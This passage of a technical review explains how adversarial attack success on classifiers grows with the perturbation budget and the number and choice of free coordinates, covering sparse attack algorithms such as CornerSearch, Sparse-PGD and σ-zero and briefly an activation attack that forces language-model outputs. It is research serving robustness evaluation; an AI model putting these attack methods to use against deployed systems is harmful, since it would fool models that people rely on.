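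Cubuk and colleagues explained the pattern by how often the two highest class scores nearly tie. If a model drew its scores independently at random, the gap between the first and second would have a positive density at zero, which gives B = 1. The density of the gap between the first and third would start at zero and rise in proportion to the gap, which gives B = 2. They acknowledged that the independence assumption is not obviously valid, and trained networks don't draw their scores independently, but the measured gaps between the top two scores had the predicted shape near zero. In more than 95% of successful one-step attacks with budgets below 50 on the 0–255 scale, the class with the second-highest score was the first to overtake the top class.

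For the ImageNet networks, the fit covered budgets below 0.2 on that scale, which is a fifth of the smallest change an image file can store. Even at these budgets, the networks lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. Success may therefore stop growing in proportion to the budget before the budget reaches the sizes most image studies use. Standardised table columns are different, because a value such as income can usually change by a small fraction of a standard deviation.

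More recent measurements suggest that proportional growth is common but not universal. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimated full-attack margins for 12 MNIST networks with a verifier, a program that either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of margins. If the margins were log-normal, their density would be zero at zero, so the success curve would start flat instead of rising in proportion to ε.

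With at most 100 test images per network, the test had little power to detect what happens very close to zero. Still, growth was clearly not proportional for one network. On its training images, the verifier found misclassifications for 51% of the images at ε = 0.04 but no possible misclassification at 0.012, where proportional growth would have implied about 15%. For another network, the figures were 34% and 7%, which correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, within Cubuk and colleagues' range.

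A linear model can also have a curve that starts flat. One example in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* is a classifier that averages many weakly informative features, each shifted by a small amount η depending on the class. It is accurate without an attack but has little robustness at budgets of 2η or more. Averaging cancels most of the noise, so the scores and margins cluster around η. The success rate therefore stays near zero for small budgets and then climbs steeply.

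### Why the curve levels off

The curve must flatten eventually because the attack runs out of inputs to flip. In the example, increasing ε from 0.1 to 0.2 flips two more of the ten applicants, and an increase eight times as large, from 0.8 to 1.6, also flips only two more.

An attack that can change every pixel should reach 100% success once ε covers the whole pixel range, because the attacker can then replace the image with one from another class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, therefore recommends increasing ε until every attack succeeds. If the success rate levels off below 100%, the attack is probably flawed.

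That test doesn't carry over to restricted attacks, because the coordinates outside S stay fixed and may prevent the prediction from changing, whatever values the free coordinates take. The success curve then levels off at the share of inputs with finite restricted margins. For a linear score with no limits on the data range, that share is 100% unless all the weights on S are zero, in which case it is 0%. With a limited data range or a nonlinear model, the share can also lie between 0% and 100%.

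A weak search can also make success level off as the budget grows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on some datasets, the one-step attack failed on some inputs however large they made ε. Cubuk and colleagues also saw the error level off at large budgets and suggested that a separate mechanism was responsible. In their one-step attacks, a poor search may explain part of the plateau.

### Where neural networks depart from the formula

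An auditor can estimate a network's restricted margin by using the slopes of the score gap at x in place of the weights. The estimate is exact if the slopes are constant throughout the box. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and have constant slopes within each one. If the box extends beyond the region containing x, the estimate can be badly wrong.

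In the modified credit model from the previous section, x₄ starts at 0 and lowers the applicant's score by 5 points for every unit above 0.1. With S = {2, 4}, the slopes at x are −1 and 0, so the formula estimates a margin of 0.90. But for budgets above 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by ε + 5(ε − 0.1), which reaches 0.9 at ε = 0.233, so the true margin is about a quarter of the estimate.

Curvature can make the true margin larger or smaller than the linear estimate. Suppose only one coordinate is free and the score is 0.9 − 2.5t + 2t² after a change of t. The linear estimate is 0.36, but the score never falls below 0.12, so the true margin is infinite. If the last term is −2t² instead, the score reaches zero at t = 0.29.

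In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the linear approximation holds in seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They recorded the smallest perturbation at which an encoder's response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. In random directions, the median was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. The approximation failed at even smaller perturbations in the direction where it predicts the largest response.

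DeepFool's first step aims 2% beyond the predicted boundary, so it would change the label of every image if the classifier were linear. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, it changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, although the score gap typically moved by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. For these full attacks under an l2 limit, the linear estimate was usually too small but a reasonable first guess.

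These results are compatible with proportional growth. If every true margin were 1.3 times its linear estimate, the success curve would stretch along the budget axis but keep its shape. The estimate also tends to be more accurate where proportional growth depends on it most. Cubuk and colleagues found on MNIST that it was most accurate for the images that were easiest to flip.

Adversarial training makes the estimate less reliable. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined versions of one network trained with increasingly large l2 budgets. The networks' sensitivity to small random changes fell sharply, but the linear approximation still failed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels. Smaller slopes give larger estimated margins, so the formula extrapolates further beyond the range where it holds.

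Under suitable assumptions, linear reasoning can still give a lower bound on the success rate. In the credit model, S = {1, 3} carries 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the total absolute weight, so the restricted attack at ε does exactly as well as a full attack at 0.71ε. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a related result for two-class models under an l2 limit, assuming that the gradient changes smoothly or hardly at all near each input. The share of inputs on which a restricted attack succeeds is then at least the share whose linear margin is below some fraction of ε, minus an allowance for inputs with weak or poorly aligned gradients. The fraction depends on how much of the gradient lies in the directions the attacker may use.

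Moving at right angles to the gradient can bring an input closer to the boundary unless the score is linear. In the modified credit model, for example, the slope for x₄ is zero at the applicant's position, yet changing x₄ alone flips the decision at ε = 0.28.

### Measuring the curve

An attack that takes a fixed budget can be rerun at each point on the curve, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests a binary search for each input instead. If the attack succeeds at ε = 0.4, the next run uses 0.2, and if that fails, the one after uses 0.3. Ten halvings narrow a range of 0 to 1 to about 0.001. Sorting the resulting budgets gives the whole curve. Minimum-norm attacks avoid the repeated runs by searching directly for the smallest successful perturbation. Scionis and colleagues built one from a projected gradient attack, which shrinks its budget after each success and expands it otherwise.

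A successful attack proves only that the margin is no larger than the budget it used. The measured curve therefore lies on or below the curve for a perfect attack, and a better search can only raise it. Scionis and colleagues run several attacks and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each input. A verifier gives a lower bound on the margin, but Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give reliable distributions for networks trained on colour photographs and traffic signs.

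A full curve also shows whether a conclusion holds at more than one budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, all trained to resist attacks, at a range of budgets. Under l2 limits, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places, and under l-infinity limits every ImageNet model changed rank by at least two. The two MNIST networks described above also changed places. The one with no possible misclassifications at a budget of 0.012 was the less robust at 0.04.

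Comparisons between free sets carry the same risk. In the two-class linear model, the curves for {1, 3} and {2, 4} cannot cross, because the ratio between the margins under the two sets is the same for every applicant. In a network, one set may flip more inputs at small budgets and another may flip more at larger ones. The order is certain there only when one set contains the other and the attack is perfect.

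Researchers can also choose a target success rate and read the budget off the curve. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) sets a target for the relative loss of accuracy and looks for the ε that produces it. For the ten applicants and S = {1, 3}, any budget from 0.18 up to just below 0.24 meets a target flip rate of 40%. This method makes budgets less arbitrary across datasets with different scales, but it fixes the success rate in advance, so that rate is no longer evidence of how strongly the model depends on S.

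## How success depends on the number of free coordinates

A success curve shows how the success rate rises with the budget ε when the set of free coordinates is fixed. Freeing more coordinates also raises the success rate. Godfrey and colleagues attacked three image classifiers over a grid of budgets and set sizes, and found that the two changes are nearly interchangeable when the free coordinates are chosen at random. An attack on a random tenth of the coordinates does about as well as an attack on all of them with a tenth of the budget.

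### Three networks, random free sets

| Data | Network | d | Accuracy without attack | Images attacked | Values of ε and of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two-layer convolutional network | 784 | 98.95% | whole validation set | 32 each |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet9 | 3,072 | 91.72% | whole validation set | 32 each |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 150,528 | 72.84% | 10,000 of 50,000 | 8 each |

They drew a new random set of k coordinates for every image, so the measured rate reflects typical sets of size k rather than one unusual set. In a colour image, a coordinate is a single colour value, so the attack might be able to change a pixel's red value but not its green one. They counted any prediction that differed from the true label as an error, including mistakes the model made without an attack, so the curves start at about 27% for ImageNet and 1% for MNIST.

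The curves for different k had the same shape but were stretched along the budget axis. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against ε·k/d instead of ε, the curves almost coincided for all three networks. Under an l2 limit, they almost coincided when plotted against ε·√(k/d). One formula covers both cases:

success rate ≈ g(ε · (k/d)^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the order of the norm that limits the perturbation. For the l2 norm, p and q are both 2. For the l-infinity norm, p is infinite and q is 1, which leaves ε·k/d. The function g is the same for every k but differs between networks, and identifying it is outside the study's scope.

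The evidence for the match is visual, since the paper gives no numerical measure of how closely the curves agree. The curves start at the same point, so they would agree at the smallest budgets under any scaling. A meaningful test of the scaling is therefore whether they agree where success rises.

### Averaging over random sets

The l-infinity case follows from the margin formula for a linear score, by which the attack succeeds when |s(x)| is at most ε‖w_S‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights on S. If S is a random set of k coordinates, each coordinate belongs to it with probability k/d and so contributes (k/d)|wᵢ| on average. Adding up all d contributions gives

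average of ‖w_S‖₁ = (k/d) · ‖w‖₁

If the sum for each set is close to this average, the prediction flips when

|s(x)| ≤ ε · (k/d) · ‖w‖₁

The attacker's choices enter only through ε·k/d, so the success rate depends on that product alone.

The formula gives the exact average, but the sum for a single set can be far from it. In the credit model, with weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 0, the absolute weights of the six possible pairs of coordinates sum to 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their average is 1.75, half of the total of 3.5, matching the formula. For the applicant with a score of 0.9, the average sum gives a margin of 0.51. The actual margins range from 0.30 to 1.80, and at a budget of 0.5, three of the six pairs flip the decision.

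The sum of absolute weights varies less, relative to its average, over larger random sets of coordinates. If the absolute weights are distributed like the absolute values of normal random numbers, the sum for 10 random values of an ImageNet photograph typically differs from its average by about 24%, while the sum for a random tenth of the photograph differs by 0.6%. For five random columns of a 48-column table, the typical difference is 32%. The formula is therefore much more accurate for photographs than for tables when about a tenth of the coordinates are free.

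The variation is also larger when a few coordinates have most of the weight, which helps explain why the formula works less well for an l1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. Under this limit, the best attack on a linear model puts its whole budget on the free coordinate with the largest weight. For p = 1 the exponent 1/q is zero, so k should not matter. On MNIST, Godfrey and colleagues found this roughly true when a sizeable share of the coordinates was free, but not for small sets, which often include none of the coordinates with the largest weights. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell at the largest l1 budgets, and they suspected a fault in the search.

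Godfrey and colleagues note that the derivation requires a free set of coordinates for limits other than l2. Under l2, it also covers subspaces whose directions mix coordinates. Randomly drawn subspaces of this kind gave similar results on MNIST.

### Fewer coordinates, larger budget

Suppose a full attack may change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by up to 2/255. The formula predicts the same success rate for each of these attacks:

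| Free values | Share of all values | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 2/255 |
| 75,264 | 50% | 4/255 |
| 15,053 | 10% | 20/255 |
| 1,505 | 1% | 200/255 |

The last row does not account for the valid range of the pixels. A stored value of 120 can fall by at most 120 and rise by at most 135. Any value can move by at most 127.5 on average over the two directions. In a linear model, an attack with an unlimited budget can therefore match the full attack at 2/255 only if at least 1.6% of the values are free, or about 2,400. With fewer free values, the success rate levels off below that of the full attack.

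Changing a small share of the input coordinates can be enough to fool a network. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image, or about 1.1%.

Godfrey and colleagues also observed that success fell markedly only when fewer than about 10% of the coordinates were free. By their own formula, this threshold can't be fixed, because freeing only a random tenth of the coordinates has the same effect as dividing the budget by ten. That does little to weaken an attacker whose budget is much larger than it needs. It reduces a budget of 20/255 to the equivalent of a full attack at 2/255, and a budget of 2/255 to the equivalent of 0.2/255. Up to about 0.2/255, the ImageNet networks that Cubuk and colleagues tested had lost only 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. A claim that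 an attacker with access to 10% of the inputs is dangerous, or harmless, should therefore state the budget.

### The earlier result for l2 distance

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured distances instead of success rates. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes a prediction with the shortest one inside a random k-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier with d input coordinates, the second is about √(d/k) times as long. A random subspace captures about k/d of the weight vector's squared length, so the vector's projection onto the subspace is about √(k/d) times as long as the full vector. The l2 length of the shortest perturbation within the subspace is the score divided by the length of that projection.

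Their theorem also bounds the error of this estimate. For a two-class model and k of at least 250, the true ratio lies between about 0.9 and 1.13 times √(d/k) with at least 70% probability.

An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs 10 times as large an l2 budget as one who can change them all, but 100 times as large an l-infinity budget. The l2 increase is smaller because keeping the other coordinates fixed allows larger changes to the free ones under an l2 limit, whereas an l-infinity limit caps each coordinate separately.

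The two results agree when both perturbations are measured by their l2 length. Changing all 150,528 values by 2/255 gives a length of 3.0, and changing a tenth of them by 20/255 gives a length of 9.6. The second perturbation is √10 (about 3.2) times as long, which matches Fawzi and colleagues' rule.

The theorem also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small. The measure of curvature is the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. When the attacker can change a random 1% of the dimensions, this radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The condition is this strict because the attacker has to travel ten times that distance, almost parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend can move the crossing point a long way.

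Measurements on four networks came close to the prediction. The table gives the measured length divided by the predicted one, as a mean and standard deviation over 1,000 samples:

| Network | k/d = 1/4 | k/d = 1/16 | k/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
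| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages stay within 10% of the prediction, but results for single images vary more when k is small. One percent of an MNIST image's coordinates is about eight, compared with about 1,500 for ImageNet.

### A bound without the dimension

A theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) seems to lead to a different prediction. It applies to any classifier whose inputs lie in a unit cube, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the inputs of one class have a probability density of at most U, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, the theorem gives a minimum probability that a random input from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε. For l2 and l-infinity distances, the formula for this minimum contains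 ε and U but not the number of dimensions.

Godfrey and colleagues derived a prediction for restricted attacks by replacing the total number of dimensions in a theorem with the number of free dimensions. Under an l-infinity limit, the prediction is that success depends on ε alone, but in their experiments the number of free dimensions made a large difference. They declined to call the two results inconsistent, because the theorem rests on a series of inequalities and was meant to show that adversarial examples are common, not to predict success rates. The theorem's lower bound is also too weak at ordinary l-infinity budgets to conflict with any experimental result. At ε = 8/255, for example, it is negative even for perfectly evenly spread data.

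Shafahi and colleagues' theorem also concerns changes in the dimension of the whole classification problem, whereas a restricted attack changes how much of a fixed model's input is free. They consider enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and prove that doubling the height and width doubles the l2 budget at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable. The l2 length of the image doubles too, so the extra dimensions make no fundamental difference. In their experiments, enlarging the digits made ordinarily trained networks much easier to fool, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted doubling.

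A linear model shows why adding pixels differs from freeing more of the existing coordinates. If each pixel becomes four identical copies, training can give each copy a quarter of the old weight, which leaves the sum of the absolute weights and the l-infinity margin unchanged. In a fixed model, freeing four times as many random coordinates makes the sum of the absolute weights on those coordinates about four times as large. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that an attack on k free dimensions is effectively the same as a full attack on data with k dimensions. That holds if the smaller model is the original with its other inputs fixed, but not if someone trains a new model on k inputs.

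Higher resolution seems to help the attacker on real photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a range of sizes, which changes the dimension while largely preserving the content. Across several network architectures, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. The images of each class also occupied an exponentially shrinking part of the cube, so their density grew too fast for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to be useful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

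### Does the fit show that networks are locally linear?

Godfrey and colleagues take their results as further support for the theory that adversarial examples come from the locally linear behaviour of networks with many inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. In a linear model, success with random free sets depends only on ε·k/d.
2. Success against trained networks also depends on ε·k/d.
3. Networks would be unlikely to follow this rule unless they were nearly linear around their inputs.
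4. Local linearity is therefore the reason that small perturbations fool them.

The first step is sound for large free sets, as long as no small group of coordinates dominates and the data range doesn't interfere. The second is well supported for the networks tested, and Fawzi and colleagues' distances, a different measurement on different networks, also support it.

The third step is much weaker, because models that are far from linear can follow the same rule. Suppose a perturbation changes a score from 0.9 to 0.9 − u², where u is the weighted sum w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d. Every slope is zero at the original input, so under a linear approximation no small change has any effect. But the attacker can make u as large as ε‖w_S‖₁, which is about ε·(k/d)·‖w‖₁ for large random sets. The prediction flips once u reaches 0.95, so success again depends only on ε·k/d. The same is true of any model in which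 the perturbation acts through a single weighted sum.

The experiments rule out some kinds of curvature. If each coordinate separately lowered the score by aᵢδᵢ², for some positive constant aᵢ, the total drop would be about ε²·(k/d) times the sum of these constants. An attack on a random tenth of the coordinates would then need 3.2 times the budget, but in the experiments it needed ten times. This suggests that many small effects add up in proportion to the number of free coordinates, which is a weaker claim than local linearity.

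Direct measurements also suggest that the rule can hold where the linear approximation fails. In the image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the approximation failed for perturbations of a fraction of a grey level, far smaller than most attacks allow. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured less curvature near CIFAR-10 test images within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. Experiments with random subspaces may therefore make a boundary look flatter than it is where a full attack crosses it.

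The fourth step would not follow even if the third held. A linear model whose margins were all 100 times larger would follow the same rule, yet every attack of ordinary size would fail against it. The rule describes how success changes with k, but it doesn't explain why a budget of 2/255 is enough. A linear explanation of that also requires the slopes to be large in total compared with the gaps between scores.

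Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved decision boundaries further from the images and made them flatter, so the more robust network had the more linear boundaries. This counts against the simple view that more linear networks are easier to fool. It doesn't refute the explanation that many small effects add up, because training can reduce the slopes and the curvature together.

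The rule also doesn't test rival explanations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* attributes vulnerability to features that share directions inside a network and so interfere with one another. Its experiments narrowed an internal layer of vision transformers, image networks built on the same architecture as language models. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while robustness to attacks was low at every width. The paper takes this as evidence against a general loss of capacity as the cause of vulnerability. Interference and local linearity could both contribute, since features can share directions in a linear model too.

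### Newer models and other free sets

Godfrey and colleagues tested three image classifiers, all convolutional networks with ordinary training. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on vision transformers, adversarially trained networks or models of tabular data.

In the nearest later test, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed language models' activations, the internal numbers into which a model converts each token (a word or piece of a word). Fort tried to make the model continue a random text with a random sequence of tokens, and recorded the longest sequence the attack could force half of the time. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling all 2,048 activations of one input token was enough to dictate roughly 120 output tokens.

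Fort then let the attack change only a random half, quarter or eighth of the activation numbers. The length of the sequence it could control fell in proportion, so a random quarter would control about 30 tokens. This resembles the k/d rule, but the attack had no limit comparable to ε, and the outcome was a length instead of a success rate. Fort also gives a different explanation, that the attack's power depends on the number of dimensions the attacker controls relative to the number needed to specify the output. A result that grows in proportion to k is therefore not, by itself, evidence for local linearity.

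The restriction to random sets matters most in practice. Godfrey and colleagues suggest extrapolating from a full attack to estimate the risk from an attacker who controls 50 of 500 inputs. Under an l-infinity limit, this means running the full attack at a tenth of the budget. The estimate works for a typical random set of 50, but an attacker who takes over one sensor gets 50 related inputs, whose share of the model's total weight may be far more or far less than a tenth.

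## How much it matters which coordinates are free

The random-set law describes free sets of average strength, but two sets of the same size can differ greatly in strength. For a linear score, the restricted margin shrinks as the sum of absolute weights on the free set S grows, so the most damaging set of k coordinates is the one with the k largest absolute weights.

Suppose a two-class linear model has ten coordinates, one with a weight of 5 and nine with weights of 0.5. The absolute weights add up to 9.5. An attacker who can change only the coordinate with the large weight needs 9.5/5, or 1.9, times the full attack's budget, while one who can change only a single small-weight coordinate needs 9.5/0.5, or 19, times. The random-set law gives 10 times, which isn't close to either figure.

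The gap narrows as the sets grow. Each entry below is the required budget as a multiple of the full attack's:

| Free coordinates | With the large weight | Without it | Random-set law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.06 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Even when an attacker controls nine coordinates, the choice of coordinates can change the required budget by a factor of two. An attacker who controls all nine coordinates with small weights needs a larger budget than one who controls only the coordinate with the large weight.

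The ranking by weight assumes that every coordinate can move by the full ε. If the data range prevents this, the ranking depends on the weight multiplied by the distance the coordinate can move. Suppose ε is 0.6 but the coordinate with the large weight can fall by only 0.05. It can then shift the score by at most 0.25, while a coordinate with a weight of 0.5 can shift it by 0.3. At ε = 0.04, both can move by the full ε, so the coordinate with the large weight ranks first again. The most damaging set of coordinates can therefore change with ε, even in a linear model.

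Some attacks give the coordinates different budgets. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, let each pixel change only in proportion to how much the colours vary around it, to make the changes hard to see. A pixel that exactly matches its neighbours along a row or column can't change at all, even if its weight is large.

### How the set is chosen

Access or policy often fixes the free set. An intruder may control one sensor, a company may supply only some columns of a shared table, and an auditor may free only the columns linked to a protected attribute, as Wasif and colleagues did. The set is then the same for every input and isn't chosen for its effect on the model. With five free columns in the ten-weight model, the attacker needs 1.4 times the full budget if they include the one with the large weight and 3.8 times if they don't. The random-set law gives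 2 in both cases, so it can't replace an attack restricted to the actual set.

An attacker can also compute a saliency score for each coordinate in advance and free the k coordinates with the highest scores. The simplest score is the absolute slope of the loss at the original input. This score gives the best set for a two-class linear model whose coordinates can all move by ε. GreedyPixel, one of the attacks compared in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), orders the pixels by their slopes at the original image, changes them one at a time and never revises the order.

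In a neural network, the gradients change as the attack moves the input, so testing changes directly can rank pixels better than gradients do. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours and ranks these single changes by how much they close the gap between the class scores. It then combines several changes, chosen at random with a preference for those ranked highest. On CIFAR-10, it changed a median of 2 pixels per image, compared with 47 for JSMA, an older attack that ranks pixels by gradients. On MNIST, the medians were 7 for CornerSearch and 46 for JSMA.

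The better ranking takes a lot of computation. With eight trials per pixel, ranking the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph takes about 400,000 passes through the network before the attack has combined any changes. A ranking of single changes can also miss coordinates that matter only together. If a score contains the product x₁x₂ and both values are zero, changing either one alone leaves the product at zero, but changing both does not.

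### Choosing again for every input

A sparse attack chooses its coordinates anew for each input. If the size of each change is also limited, the attack may use any perturbation with at most k nonzero entries, each at most ε in magnitude. The allowed region is the union of the boxes for every possible free set of size k. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which is too many sets to attack one by one.

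Croce and Hein adapted the projected gradient attack to this region by working out the exact projection:

1. Clip every entry of δ to the budget and the data range.
2. For each entry, calculate how much closer the projected point would be, in squared distance, if the entry kept its clipped value instead of returning to zero.
3. Keep the k entries with the largest gains and set the rest to zero.

For example, a step might give δ = (0.30, −0.08, 0.12), with ε = 0.10 and k = 1. Clipping gives (0.10, −0.08, 0.10). The first entry's gain is 0.30² − 0.20² = 0.05, and the other two gains are about 0.006 and 0.014, so the projection keeps only the first entry and gives (0.10, 0, 0). For colour images, Croce and Hein add up the gains of a pixel's three colour values and keep or drop the pixel as a whole.

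An exact projection doesn't guarantee a good search. Zhong and Liu (2024) note in *Sparse-PGD* that this kind of attack easily gets trapped at a local maximum. One reason is that the change to every pixel outside the chosen set is reset to zero after each step. To enter the set, a pixel must change more in a single step than other pixels have built up over many steps.

Zhong and Liu avoid this by storing a proposed change and a separate score for every pixel. Each step updates both with gradients, and the k pixels with the highest scores form the current set. A pixel can therefore build up its score over several steps before it enters the set. If the set stays the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, the attack resets the scores to random values.

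*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) had already separated the choice of coordinates from the size of the changes, limiting both k and ε. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find the k coordinates with the largest predicted effect (the linear top-k rule) and moves part of the way towards that choice. It needs no projection, because a point part of the way between two allowed choices also satisfies the attack's relaxed limits.

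They tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with 268,203 colour values each, and measured ε on the 0–255 scale. Success rates for Inception-v3, an image classifier, fall into a pattern when grouped by the product of k and ε:

| k·ε | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 2,550 | 10.2% (k = 200) | 28.9% (k = 20) | 19.9% (k = 10) |
| 5,000 to 5,100 | 52.4% (k = 500) | 60.3% (k = 50) | 60.2% (k = 20) |
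| 10,000 to 12,750 | 89.0% (k = 1,000) | 90.0% (k = 100) | 90.1% (k = 50) |

The product matters for random sets too, but chosen sets do far more damage. At k = 1,000, the attack changes 0.37% of the values. By the random-set law, changing a random 0.37% with ε = 10 would do only as much damage as a full attack with a budget of 0.037. Even at five times that budget, the ImageNet networks that Cubuk and colleagues tested lost at most 25 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the 89% must come from the choice of coordinates.

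In a linear model, if the number of free coordinates times ε is held fixed, an attack should do better with fewer coordinates and a larger ε, because the attacker takes the largest weights first. The last two rows of the table show little sign of this. The network's sensitivity may be spread over many values, or the pixel range may cancel the advantage by stopping values from moving by the full ε.

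### Sparse attacks without a separate ε

Several newer attacks limit only the number of changes, so each changed value can move anywhere in its valid range. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search for the fewest values that must change to cause a misclassification. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth sum in which each entry contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

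with σ = 0.001. An entry of zero contributes nothing, and an entry of 0.3 contributes 0.99, almost a full count. After each step, the attack also sets small entries to zero. It raises the threshold for this when the image is already misclassified and lowers it when it isn't.

For four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the median number of changed values was between 11 and 32 out of 3,072. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was five. These medians include images that the networks misclassified without any attack, which count as needing zero changes, so the typical correctly classified image needs more.

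Such large changes also test how well slopes identify the most damaging coordinates. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured this partway through pixel attacks on two ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks. It took the 0.1% of unchanged pixels with the largest predicted effect. On average, changing one of them was predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05, slightly helping the correct class.

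This failure is probably less severe at small budgets. The predicted effect of a change is proportional to the size of the change, while the bound on the prediction's error grows with the square of that size. Reducing the maximum change from the full pixel range to 8/255 divides the predicted effect by about 32 and the bound by about 1,000. Ranking coordinates by slope should therefore work better for a restricted attack with a small ε than for one that can replace a pixel's colour completely.

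The 2026 attack uses the gradient to choose candidate pixel swaps and set the colour of each new pixel, but it keeps a swap only if the true loss improves. Without this check, the share of images that survived the attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. With the check, the attack was stronger than the standard combination of three sparse attacks, or within one point of it, in 17 of 18 settings, and it was significantly stronger in eight.

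*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the fixed limit ε on each change with a term that automatically shrinks the largest changes, so the largest change can differ from image to image. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes, adds a cap on each change, and tests how their success varies as the cap tightens.

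In a linear model, the best attack under a limit on the total change and a cap on the change to each coordinate is again a top-k attack. With a total limit of 0.4 and no cap, the attacker in the ten-weight example puts the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight and shifts the score by 2. A cap of 0.1 forces the attacker to spread the change over four coordinates, which reduces the shift to 0.65.

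### From a sparse attack to a fixed set

A perfect sparse attack limits what any fixed free set of the same size can achieve. If changes confined to some set S of k coordinates can flip a prediction within ε, the sparse attack may use those same changes, so it flips the prediction too. For perfect attacks with the same k and ε, this gives

average over random sets ≤ best fixed set ≤ set chosen for each input

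If a perfect sparse attack with k = 5 flips 8% of predictions, an attack restricted to any particular five columns can flip at most 8%, whether an intruder controls those columns or an auditor selects them.

A sparse attack, which chooses coordinates separately for each input, can have the same success rate as the best fixed set of the same size or a much higher one. In a two-class linear model where every coordinate can move by ε, the same k coordinates are the most damaging for every input, so choosing them separately gains nothing. But suppose each applicant's decision can be flipped through only one of ten columns, and each column works for a tenth of applicants. A sparse attack on one column then flips every decision, while an attack on any fixed column flips only 10%. A high success rate for sparse attacks therefore doesn't show that a particular fixed set is dangerous.

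A sparse attack's low success rate is evidence of robustness only if the attack searches well. Imtiaz and colleagues also ran a projected gradient attack with both limits, taken from Croce and Hein, on Inception-v3. With k = 1,000 and ε = 10, it succeeded on 11.2% of images, compared with 89.0% for their own attack. Their attack also misses adversarial examples that other methods find. When Zhong and Liu tested it with 20 pixels and no separate ε on four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, the networks kept 38.5% to 42.7% accuracy. A combination of two versions of Sparse-PGD and a random search reduced accuracy to between 5.3% and 6.7%.

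Even that combination misses successful perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist scattered pixel changes, accuracy was 61.7% when the attack could change any 20 pixels. When Zhong and Liu confined the changes to two 3-by-3 pixel blocks, accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such blocks contain at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel attack could have made all the same changes and must have missed a successful perturbation on at least 15% of the images.

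An auditor can reduce this error by pooling results, counting a flip by any attack on at most k coordinates as a flip for the sparse attack, whether the coordinates were fixed in advance or chosen by the attack. Only a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation flips the prediction, removes the dependence on the search. A certificate for all changes to at most k coordinates also covers every fixed set of that size.

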